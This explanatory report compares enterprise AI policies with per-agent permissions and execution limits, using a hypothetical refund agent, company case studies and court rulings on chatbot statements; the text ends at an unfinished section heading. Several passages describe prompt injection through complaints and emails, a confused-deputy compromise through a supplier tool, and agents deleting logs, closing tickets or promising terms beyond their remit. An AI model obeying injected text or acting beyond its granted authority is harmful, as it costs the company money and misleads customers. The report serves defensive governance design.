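# Governing what AI agents may do: permissions and execution limits compared with enterprise-wide AI policies

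## What an enterprise AI policy settles and what an agent's permissions settle

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal using software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, write code and move money. They govern these agents at two levels. An enterprise AI policy is an organisation-wide document that sets out principles, approved uses, duties and responsibilities for AI. A permission lets one identified agent take one kind of action on stated resources under stated conditions. An execution limit restricts permitted actions, for example by setting a maximum amount or a maximum number per hour. A company can have a thorough policy and still have no rule on whether its customer-service agent may refund $400 without approval.

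The main general guidance on agents comes from two government publications, neither of which binds any company. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), whose version 1.5 dates from May 2026 and was updated in June.

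### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software such as an order database, an email sender or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format with stated arguments, such as "refund order 123 for $40". The payment software runs the request and returns the result as text, the model processes the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. No money moves until the payment software runs the request, so a company can add a check before that step.

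IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions that the agent's tools and permissions make possible. Autonomy is how far the agent decides what to do within that space without a person's involvement. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. In IMDA's illustration, one software-engineering agent can search and read any file while diagnosing a fault but cannot change files. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step. The first agent has more autonomy than the second but much less power to do damage.

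Once an agent's tools can change something, its errors can do a different kind of harm. Patel's trade-press opinion article, *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, uses returns as an example. An assistant that misstates the returns policy gives a customer wrong information, but an agent that refunds the wrong order spends the company's money.

A hypothetical retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and uses an agent to handle them. All figures in this example are illustrative.

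| Amount requested | Requests a day | Average | Daily total | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 900 | $40 | $36,000 | Pays the refund alone |
| Between $100 and $500 | 90 | $200 | $18,000 | Proposes the refund to a person for approval |
| Above $500 | 10 | $800 | $8,000 | Passes the case to staff |

If the retailer grants every request in full, it pays out $62,000 a day, 58% of it without anyone checking the payment first. The $100 and $500 boundaries are execution limits. Requests in the middle group go through an approval step, where a proposed action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Someone at the retailer has to decide where to set the boundaries, based on the risk of each action and the retailer's legal duties.

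### What a published policy contains

Konecta's *Artificial Intelligence management and governance Policy* (2025) is a useful example because the company, a multinational provider of customer-management services, could plausibly run an agent like the retailer's. Konecta's board of directors approved the policy on 16 December 2025.

The document's stated purpose is the ethical, responsible and secure adoption of AI. It applies to every company in the group, in every country where the group operates, and to employees, suppliers and contractors. It sets out eleven principles, including privacy, non-discrimination, traceability and a right to complain and seek redress. In line with the European Union's AI Act, it prohibits five kinds of use, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions for some. The legal department drafts and maintains the text, the board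 approves and interprets it, and people who breach it face disciplinary measures.

An enterprise policy also settles how much risk is acceptable. Konecta's policy sets minimum requirements for each use of AI according to its level of risk. Under the *Policy on the Responsible Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) of Iberdrola, a Spanish energy company, the company generally does not develop or use AI systems that count as high-risk, though its IT division can make exceptions for good reason. Much of the rest of that policy lists things the company "shall endeavour" to do.

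If Konecta gave an agent a refund tool, its AI policy would require the company to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system and to explain in simple terms any automated decision with significant economic consequences for them. It would also have to keep the agent's decisions traceable and give customers a way to complain. An agent that refused refunds without giving reasons or a way to appeal would probably breach the policy, at least where the sums were significant.

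But the policy contains no amounts, list of tools or approval thresholds. A developer who read all twenty pages would not know whether the agent may pay $100 or $1,000 on its own, whether a supervisor must review a $200 refund first, or how many refunds the agent may issue in an hour. Konecta's board left such details to a separate implementation procedure and to the internal rules that each group company must adopt. That is reasonable, because a board that set refund limits itself would have to meet every time one changed.

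SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022) addressed individual systems more directly. It required staff at the German software company to define a system's "decision-making degrees of freedom" before implementation. For the retailer's agent, staff would have to write down the $100 and $500 boundaries and what happens on each side of them. The policy gave no guidance on where to set such boundaries. SAP also applies its principles to particular projects by requiring every AI use case to complete an impact assessment at the start of development (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, 2023).

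### The two levels side by side

| | Enterprise AI policy | An agent's permissions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All AI in the organisation and the people who build, buy or use it | One agent, one kind of action, stated resources |
| Author | The board or senior leaders, with a department such as legal or IT | The team that builds and runs the agent, within the uses that leaders have approved |
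| Precision | Terms that need interpretation, such as "fair" or "proportionate" | Values that software can compare, such as $100 |
| How it takes effect | People learn it and apply it in their work | Software allows or refuses each tool call |
| How often it changes | Reviews about once a year, new versions less often | Whenever the tools, the task or the risks change |
| What counts as a breach | A person fails in a duty, and managers judge the failure afterwards | An action outside the grant takes place |

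The work of writing policies and permissions is less neatly divided than the table suggests. The Australian Government's *AI policy guide and template* (2026) follows the usual arrangement, in which a senior leader owns the company policy and the chief executive or board approves it. But IMDA also expects those leaders to define the permitted uses of agents, including limits on the data an agent may reach. Product teams then turn the approved use into a design, and security teams set baseline safeguards. In the retailer's case, the head of customer service might well choose the $100 figure while an engineer writes the rule that enforces it. If the two never talk, the enforced limit can differ from the written one.

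Enterprise AI policies change slowly. SAP (2026) put the third version of its policy into force on 15 June 2026, about four and a half years after the first. Iberdrola's board first approved its policy in May 2022 and last amended it in December 2025, and the IT division must review it at least once a year. That pace suits a statement of values but not a refund limit, which the retailer might want to cut from $100 to $50 within hours during a wave of fraud. IMDA expects agents in complex settings to need permissions that change during their work, depending on the context and the task.

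A breach also means something different at each level, which can confuse an audit. If the retailer's agent requests a $300 refund on its own authority and the software refuses it, no money is lost and the refusal is evidence that the control works, although repeated refusals would be worth investigating. If the agent pays $90 to a customer who plainly did not deserve it, the payment is within the agent's permission and the access logs show nothing wrong, but the retailer may have breached its own policy. An auditor therefore cannot estimate violations at one level by counting them at the other.

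### What each level leaves undone

The Consumer Goods Forum's *From principle to practice* (2026) says, "Principles are meaningless without a structure to enforce them." The structure it describes consists of roles, responsibilities and processes, with review checkpoints that companies may consider for agents, and people run all of it. They can catch a badly designed refund agent before launch, but they wouldn't stop a mistaken $4,000 refund at three in the morning. To stop it, software has to compare the amount with a limit and refuse the request. Writing the limit into the model's instructions isn't enough because, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), prompting makes a violation less likely but doesn't strictly prevent it.

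A company cannot turn its whole AI policy into software rules, as Koch (2026) shows in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. Koch's example is a procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders under five company requirements. One is that a person must approve purchases above EUR 5,000. Koch rates this as highly enforceable while the agent is running, because the software has the amount before the order goes out and the comparison has one right answer. Another requirement is that the ranking of suppliers should stay fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch rates this one low, because the system has no number that measures fairness before the order goes out.

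Koch considers a rule suitable for runtime enforcement when software can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is crisp, and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. The case for a runtime rule is stronger if the harm is hard to undo, and weaker if people can only assess the harm afterwards. The retailer's $100 limit meets these criteria easily, while "Treat customers fairly" fails nearly all of them. For example, two customers might report the same damaged coat, and one receives $90 within a minute while the other receives nothing because she described the damage in clumsy English. Both outcomes are within the agent's limits, and only a person who compares many such cases is likely to see the pattern. Koch therefore assigns fairness to system design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

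Koch proposes translating the principle into a rule with a form that has seven fields: who acts, what kind of action it is, what the action affects, under what conditions, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves and who is accountable. The retailer might fill it in like this: the refund agent may issue a refund of up to $100 against a customer's paid order; the software allows the payment and records the order, the amount and the rule it applied; the head of customer service is accountable. The accountability field is easy to skip but probably matters most, because it connects the rule to the responsibilities in the policy.

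Translating a policy into a rule that software can enforce can change its meaning. A team might convert "treat customers fairly" into "refund every request under $100", which software can enforce perfectly but which rewards whoever asks most often. Koch lists this danger among the things an evaluation should check. The method has had no such evaluation. Koch gives one worked example and leaves trials in real companies to future work. The argument for splitting requirements between the levels does not depend on those trials, because it rests on what software can observe before a payment, which anyone can check for a given requirement.

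Published standards, like company policies, generally set objectives without specifying how to enforce them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that includes a control to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". An auditor can ask a company how it meets that objective, but the standard leaves the mechanism to the company. So does the general risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which has also begun work on standards specific to agents. Koch observes that an organisation can therefore satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful controls when it acts.

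### Delegated authority, and where the comparison with staff breaks down

Firms faced a version of this problem long before software agents. A chief executive cannot sign every invoice, so firms delegate and set spending limits. A shop assistant may refund small sums, a manager larger ones, and anything above that goes to head office. Firms combine these limits with separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a payment may not also approve it, so that a theft or a mistake would have to involve two people.

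Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, carry this arrangement over to agents. Institutions, they point out, already delegate by approving rules and leaving the individual actions to whoever works under them. They define a delegation envelope, the region of the action space in which an agent may act without asking. In simplified notation, with A as the action space and a as one possible action:

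D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action belongs to the envelope D only if it passes all four tests. For a refund, σ checks whether the action is what the customer requested, on the right order. ε checks whether the grounds are admissible, such as a current order record rather than the customer's word. π covers method, such as whether the agent checked the order before paying, and ι covers authority, including the $100 limit. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the boundary, and hands the matter over or does nothing when it is outside. The retailer's three groups of requests match these cases closely. A spending limit alone would allow a $40 refund on the wrong order, but the formula places that refund outside the envelope because it fails σ.

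Armesto and Kolb add that steps that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. A firm may allow someone to draft and approve payments, but forbid that person to do both for the same payment. The retailer follows this rule when its agent proposes a $200 refund and an employee approves it. Having a second copy of the same model approve the refund would formally satisfy the rule but defeat much of its purpose, since a message that misled the first copy could also mislead the second.

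An approval also has to apply only to the action approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a fictional company in which an employee, Jane, delegates payments to an agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000. When Jane approves a payment that the agent could not make alone, her approval covers only that payment, and the agent's next proposal faces the same limits as before. People often relax such limits informally. A manager who has approved fifty refunds of $200 may start telling their assistant not to ask. An agent's limit should change only when someone with the authority to change it does so deliberately.

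A delegation can meet all these conditions and still be unwise. Armesto and Kolb note that "authorized" in their framework means authorized under the policy in force, which may be a bad one. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no deployment.

So the old model supplies much of the structure and is worth keeping, but it rests on assumptions about the people who work within it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that governance designed for humans does not always carry over to agents. Speed is one reason. IMDA notes that agents make decisions so fast that oversight may fail to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. An agent that misreads the returns policy can repeat the error on every matching request as soon as it arrives, whereas a clerk works through a queue and a colleague may notice the mistake within a few hours.

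The number of decisions an agent makes compounds this problem. If the retailer's agent wrongly grants 1% of the small refunds, it makes nine such payments a day, each well under $100. At the average amount, they total about $360 a day, or roughly $10,800 over a 30-day month. A spending limit caps the damage of a single decision, which was often enough when people made the decisions, because one person can make only so many in a day. Sending all 1,000 requests to staff would slow decisions to a human pace again, but it would remove most of the reason for having the agent. IMDA also warns that people who must continuously approve an agent's actions tire of the alerts and begin to over-trust it.

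The third difference, and the hardest to repair, is that an agent takes in instructions and information through the same channel, as text. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A customer of the invented retailer might write in a complaint that head office has already approved a full refund for the order. People fall for such tricks too, but a swindler has to deceive clerks one at a time, and clerks grow suspicious and talk to each other, whereas a message that works on the agent once may keep working until somebody notices.

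The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation, for convenience, gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges through it, modifies contracts and approves payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent made the payments under its own identity. In the older model, a signature from the right person was decent evidence that they had meant to pay, but here a genuine signature carries out the attacker's intention.

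A spending limit still helps in this situation, as long as software outside the model enforces it. A message can persuade the model to request a $5,000 refund, but a payment service that rejects any refund above $100 from this agent will still block it. A human clerk obeys a limit partly because they know the rule and fear being fired. A firm can't rely on that with an agent, so it needs software to enforce the limit.

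Agents also make it harder to keep the records that delegation relies on. A firm normally knows who its staff are before it gives them authority. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that this fails for agents because they can start and stop faster than a company can register them, because a model selects their actions and so nobody has a complete list in advance, and because anyone able to call the right software interface can create one. Both authors work for the company Aurite AI and present their own control system as the remedy, so they have an interest in the problem being large, but at least the second point follows from what an agent is.

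A firm's written limits may not match how it actually makes decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company that sets up an agent to pre-approve discount requests according to the roles recorded in its software. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks the formal right to approve, but it cannot detect that everyone actually relies on someone with no formal authority in the system to make these decisions. In real offices, staff work around bad authority tables every day, which is why the tables survive. An agent follows the table, so a retailer should find out who has really been approving the $300 refunds before it copies its old refund limits into software.

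## Deciding which actions the agent may take and who answers for them

A company can set one agent's permissions in five steps. It lists every action the agent's tools make possible and scores the risk of each. It then assigns each action to a tier, which determines how much the agent may do without a person, and names someone who answers for the result. Finally, it records which clause of the enterprise policy each limit serves.

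### Listing the actions

The list has to start from the agent's tools, because a job description covers only what the company wants the agent to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs, and it does both because its access allows it to. A list drawn from the agent's file access would have included deleting logs, even though that was never part of its job.

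Some actions are side effects of others. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical agent that should only draft replies to support tickets. In the ticketing system, some replies automatically mark a ticket as resolved, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases and some clients get incomplete service. Similarly, the invented retailer's payment software might mark a return as complete when it pays the refund, and then nobody in the warehouse would check whether the coat came back. An engineer can find such effects only by reading each tool's documentation or trying the tool in a test system.

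Messages also belong on the list of actions. *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, by the PwC consultant Subbarayalu, describes an unnamed insurer whose agent confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included an optional term that it did not contain. The agent had access to the product information, but nobody had decided what it was allowed to confirm to a particular customer, and the insurer took three weeks to discover the error. Reading about a product and promising it to a customer are separate actions, so permission for one should not automatically include the other.

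Refusing a refund is also an action, but it is easy to miss because the agent can refuse by writing to the customer, without calling the payment software.

### Scoring each action

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood. Impact depends partly on how much error the task can tolerate. A mistake does more damage when an agent is executing financial transactions than when it is summarising internal meetings. Impact also depends on whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to someone outside the company. Actions that create legal obligations, such as a sale, are hard to reverse even when the record is easy to edit.

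Errors are more likely when an agent has more autonomy, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. They are also more likely when the task is more complex, which IMDA measures by the number of steps and the amount of analysis at each step. Systems in which several agents hand work to each other are even less predictable. If a supplier runs the agent, the company may not see enough of how it works to judge how likely an error is.

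Exposure to outside systems affects both impact and likelihood. An agent that sends data to other companies' services can leak it or overload those services, and an agent that reads outside material may meet a prompt injection. The retailer's agent never browses the web, but it still faces this risk because strangers write every complaint it reads. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which a team maps how untrusted data can move through the system. The retailer's map would show a worryingly short path from the customer's text, through the model, to the refund tool.

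IMDA's list of factors has no scale or weights, so each company has to devise its own. It's safer to let a single very bad score decide the tier than to add up the scores, because a total can hide a serious risk. Suppose the retailer's payment software also lets the agent change the card that receives a refund. The task is simple and rare, and it doesn't require the agent to read sensitive data, so most factors score low. But a thief who tricks the agent into changing the card collects the money, and the retailer will probably never get it back.

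Subbarayalu proposes six variables for scoring actions. They overlap heavily with IMDA's factors, but one of them, whether the action commits the organisation to something, is worth scoring separately because the retailer's agent writes to customers all day.

### Sorting actions into tiers

IMDA's framework includes case studies of companies that have already sorted their agents' work. These are the companies' own accounts, and those from Dayos, MSD and OCBC include no error rates.

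Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
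|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution to the employee who asked, adjusts it until that employee is satisfied, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, identifies the probable cause and writes up a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

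A reviewer audits a sample of the fully automated tickets every two weeks. Dayos says the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos built the agent on a platform it sells, so it has an interest in the story.

The tiers look sensible, though the placement of access requests is doubtful. Dayos counts them as fully reversible. A company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a file the wrong person has already read, and an audit every two weeks could leave that person plenty of time to read it. Access requests are also similar to "changes to permissions", which Dayos does not let the agent handle at all. Anyone copying these tiers would need to define the boundary between the two categories.

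MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, classifies whole agents rather than tasks. It defines five levels of agency, based on factors such as the scope of an agent's actions and permissions, the data it can reach and the degree of human oversight. Before launch, agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects and, where appropriate, to testing. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces rules while agents run. It will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

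Sorting whole agents into levels is practical for a company with many agents, but it works poorly when one agent does both harmless and dangerous things. Subbarayalu argues that authority should attach to the action. In his example, one customer-service agent may read a record freely, draft a reply, and propose a payment that a person must approve, but it cannot delete anything. A company can combine the two methods by using the agent's level to choose the review and each action's tier to set the permission.

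OCBC, a Singapore bank, gave its agents no decisions to make, which avoided most of the work of sorting out which actions to allow. At its private-banking subsidiary, the agents read clients' tax submissions, property documents and company reports, and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo. This removes the danger of an agent making a wrong decision, but a busy reviewer could still accept a wrong draft.

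### The refund agent's actions

The retailer can now fill in its own list. All entries are illustrative.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the retailer undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order behind a request | The agent reveals one customer's details to another | No | Agent acts alone, on that order only |
| Pay up to $100 | Money goes to someone who has no claim | Seldom | Agent acts alone |
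| Pay between $100 and $500 | The same, at a higher cost per case | Seldom | Agent proposes, a person approves |
| Pay more than $500 | The same, at the highest cost per case | Seldom | Staff only |
| Refuse a refund | A customer loses money that the law gives them | Yes, if someone notices | Staff only |
| Change the card that receives the money | A thief collects the refund | Seldom | The agent does not get this tool |

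To see whether these tiers make sense financially, suppose 2% of refunds go to people who should not have received them. The expected daily loss from small refunds is then 900 requests × 0.02 error rate × $40 average refund = $720.

| Refund | Wrong payments a day | Average cost of each | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 18 | $40 | $720 |
| Between $100 and $500 | 1.8 | $200 | $360 |
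| Above $500 | 0.2 | $800 | $160 |

Small refunds lose the most money in total, and nobody checks them beforehand. The tiers are still in the right order, because the average loss per request is 80 cents for a small refund, $4 for a medium one and $16 for a large one. Even if a reviewer caught every error, checking small refunds would save money only if each check cost less than 80 cents. Small refunds need controls that cost almost nothing per case, such as software that compares each request with the order record and a person who examines a sample afterwards.

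The uniform 2% error rate is probably too low for small refunds. Once customers learn that the retailer pays claims under $100 within a minute, dishonest claims are likely to concentrate below that amount. If the error rate for small refunds rose to 4%, the loss from them would double to $1,440 a day, while losses in the other two groups stayed the same. The retailer should therefore measure the rate separately for each group. The calculation also leaves out harms with no obvious price, such as revealing a customer's address to a stranger, so it can support a tier for payments but not for every action on the list.

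### Whether agents should do more than low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate and the five other agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value. Companies report going much further, with OCBC using agents to read tax documents and MSD using them to streamline producing clinical trial protocols.

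Part of the disagreement disappears if one judges single actions rather than whole jobs. Dayos's agent works in IT management, which can be very risky, but by Dayos's own scoring it acts alone only on low-risk tickets. OCBC's agents make no decisions, but their work is still hard to reconcile with the word "non-sensitive", because a client's tax return is sensitive no matter who makes the decision afterwards. On a plain reading, OCBC is doing what the agencies advise against.

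The Government of Canada gives its departments a more detailed test. It recommends starting with internal, low-risk work and adding human review whenever an agent's action changes a system, which includes spending money. A department may skip the review only if the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. The retailer's $40 refund would meet the first condition but not the second, since IMDA counts payments as irreversible. The Canadian guide doesn't apply to retailers, but it shows that a retailer accepts a real risk when it lets an agent pay even small refunds without review.

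The companies' accounts don't prove them right. Dayos reports what it saved but not how many tickets its agent got wrong, and a company whose agent had caused serious problems would be less likely to volunteer a case study. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios rather than failure rates, but they are right that a company without evidence about its own agent should begin with work where mistakes would do little harm.

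The retailer could also use ordinary software instead of an agent to refund any unopened item that the warehouse scans within the returns period. IMDA notes that such fixed workflows suit some uses better than agents do. But the agent would then be left with the harder requests, such as damaged goods, missing parcels and disputes, so its error rate would probably rise.

### Naming owners

Subbarayalu recommends a business owner and a technical owner for every agent. At the retailer, the head of customer service would answer for the $100 limit and its consequences, and an engineer would answer for whether the payment software enforces the limit.

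The Government of Canada recommends naming a delegate to cover for an agent's owner during absences. When an owner leaves, the organisation should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless another person explicitly takes it over. As an example of what happens otherwise, Subbarayalu describes a marketing agent that keeps reading live customer data for three months after its campaign has ended because no one shut it down.

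PwC Singapore, in its account in IMDA's framework, divides responsibility more finely. The firm uses three coordinated agents to draft research sections of internal reports. The use case owner confirms a legitimate business need and remains accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, including access rights. The team that built the system maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model. Employees who use the drafts check them for accuracy and approve them.

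This arrangement relies on someone reading every draft, but nobody reads the retailer's 900 small refunds before the agent pays them. Someone else therefore has to take on the duty that PwC gives its reviewers. The natural choice is the head of customer service, who decided to let the agent pay them without review. Otherwise the duty tends to fall on whichever employee opens the complaint, who had no say in that decision.

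Assigning responsibility gets harder when agents with different goals interact. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each may work as its owner intended, yet the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. A retailer with two such agents needs someone senior to both owners to answer for what the customer experiences.

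### Agents from suppliers

Many companies will buy an agent instead of building one. IMDA recommends that the contract state who is responsible for what, particularly security, performance guarantees and data protection. The buyer should also ask for technical features such as narrowly scoped access keys and logs of every tool call. If the supplier cannot provide them, the buyer can add its own controls or limit how it uses the agent, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

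MSD restricts suppliers' agents more firmly, by default allowing them to act only inside the software they come with. MSD reasons that suppliers test agents within their own products, but actions that cross between products may not have been thoroughly tested.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical failure that such containment should limit. An organisation adds a supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A good contract might let the organisation recover some of the loss from the supplier but would not have kept the attacker out.

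### Recording which policy clause a limit serves

The retailer can use a short record to trace each limit to the policy. In this illustrative record, the policy sentence is vague, as is usual, and each row makes it more specific.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy sentence | Clause 12: "People approve significant payments that an AI system proposes." |
| Requirement | A member of staff approves each refund between $100 and $500 before the retailer pays it |
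| Rule | The payment software rejects a refund in this range from the refund agent unless staff have approved that order and that amount |
| Test | Request $100, then $101 without approval, then $200 with an approval for a different order. Expect one payment and two rejections |
| Log entry | 14:02, refund agent, order 456, $200, rejected under clause 12, no approval for this order |

The head of customer service should sign off on the requirement row in particular, because defining "significant" as more than $100 is the important decision.

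The retailer can also use the record to trace limits back to clauses. If a limit serves no clause, either the limit is no longer needed or the policy is missing a clause. A clause with no limit may still have another control, such as the audits that Koch assigns to fairness, but somebody should be able to name that control.

Logs can collect more personal data than necessary. The Government of Canada recommends recording the tool, the time, the outcome and the type of information that the agent submitted, and keeping the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. The refund amount meets that test because an auditor needs it to check a $100 limit, but the full text of a customer's complaint often does not.

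### Who answers to the customer

A company can decide who internally answers for an agent's actions, but the law determines its responsibility to customers. In most places where regulators, courts or legislators have addressed the question, a company that uses an agent cannot simply blame the software.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. So a contract with the supplier can settle which company ultimately bears the cost, but the business is still responsible to its customers and the CMA.

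In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a death in the family, and the chatbot said that customers could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

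The airline lost that money because of a message, so a limit on payments would not have helped. The retailer faces the same problem. If its agent tells a customer that she will receive $400, the payment software can block the payment, but the customer still has the message. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains the problem through the law of agency, which distinguishes actual authority (what a business has allowed its representative to do) from apparent authority (what the business has led customers to believe). The retailer's permissions define only actual authority. To limit what the agent promises as well, the retailer could prevent it from stating refund amounts in its own words and have the payment software send the confirmation after paying the refund.

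In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026 (date from the law firm Härting). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, because its chatbot falsely told visitors that the company's two managing directors were medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the website texts it drew on contained no such claim.

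The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, the company had quickly added an instruction and a filter that stopped the false answers. The court took this as proof that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, and said the company could reasonably have taken the same steps before launch. A company that shows it can restrain its agent after an incident will find it hard to argue that it could not have done so earlier. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The court also left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

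DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots say. This reading goes a little beyond the Canadian decision, which rested on a lack of reasonable care. A company with good evidence of testing might have had a better argument in that case than Air Canada, which gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

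In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States, but California already had a law on liability for harm involving AI. The state's civil code, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers both the retailer and its supplier, though either can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

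A Chinese court decided a related question the other way. A user asked a general AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the promise did not bind the provider because it did not express the provider's intention, and that the provider would be liable only if it was at fault. The ruling offers retailers little reassurance, because this user had asked a general-purpose tool about a university its provider didn't run, while a customer who asks a shop's own agent about a refund is dealing with the shop about its own sale.

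All three court cases concern statements, so none covers an agent that pays the wrong person or changes the wrong record. A company planning for those errors has to reason from the general principles.

### Refunds that the retailer wrongly refuses

Most of the retailer's limits protect its own money and don't help a customer who is denied a refund the law requires. UK law gives customers rights when goods are faulty and, for some purchases, when they change their minds. Software that blocks every payment outside its rules is useful against fraud, but those rules don't determine a customer's legal rights.

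If the agent could refuse requests and wrongly refused 1% of the small ones, customers would lose $360 a day, as much as the retailer loses when the agent wrongly grants 1% of them. Wrongful payments show up in the accounts as a cost, but wrongful refusals look like a saving, so a manager who judges the agent by how much it pays out would think it was improving.

In one worked example, on refund requests, the CMA expects the business to design the agent around customers' statutory rights and its own contract terms. It also expects the business to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that decisions fit the reason for each request and the time limits and amounts that apply. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns period, for example, the business should correct this quickly.

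This is why the retailer's list allows only staff to refuse a refund. The agent can pay a small refund or pass the case to them. Staff must therefore also handle the requests that deserve a refusal. If there are many of these, the retailer may want to let the agent refuse a few clear-cut kinds, such as a second request for an order already refunded in full.

Even if the agent cannot refuse refunds, it can still pay too little. A customer who is owed $60 and receives $40 may take the money and assume the shop is right. The reviewer should therefore sample partial payments and cases the agent passed on, as well as full refunds. Complaints alone are a poor guide because they come mainly from customers who know what they are owed.

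## Giving the agent its own identity and narrow credentials

The retailer's list of permitted actions has no effect until its order and payment systems can recognise the refund agent and check what it may do. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Logging in authenticates a customer but does not authorise her to look at someone else's order.

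Companies often manage access between programs with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a user without receiving the user's password. An authorisation server, often part of the company's login system, gives the program an access token. The program attaches the token to each request, and the receiving system checks the token before acting. The token usually lists one or more scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as "orders:read".

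### One refund, from login to payment

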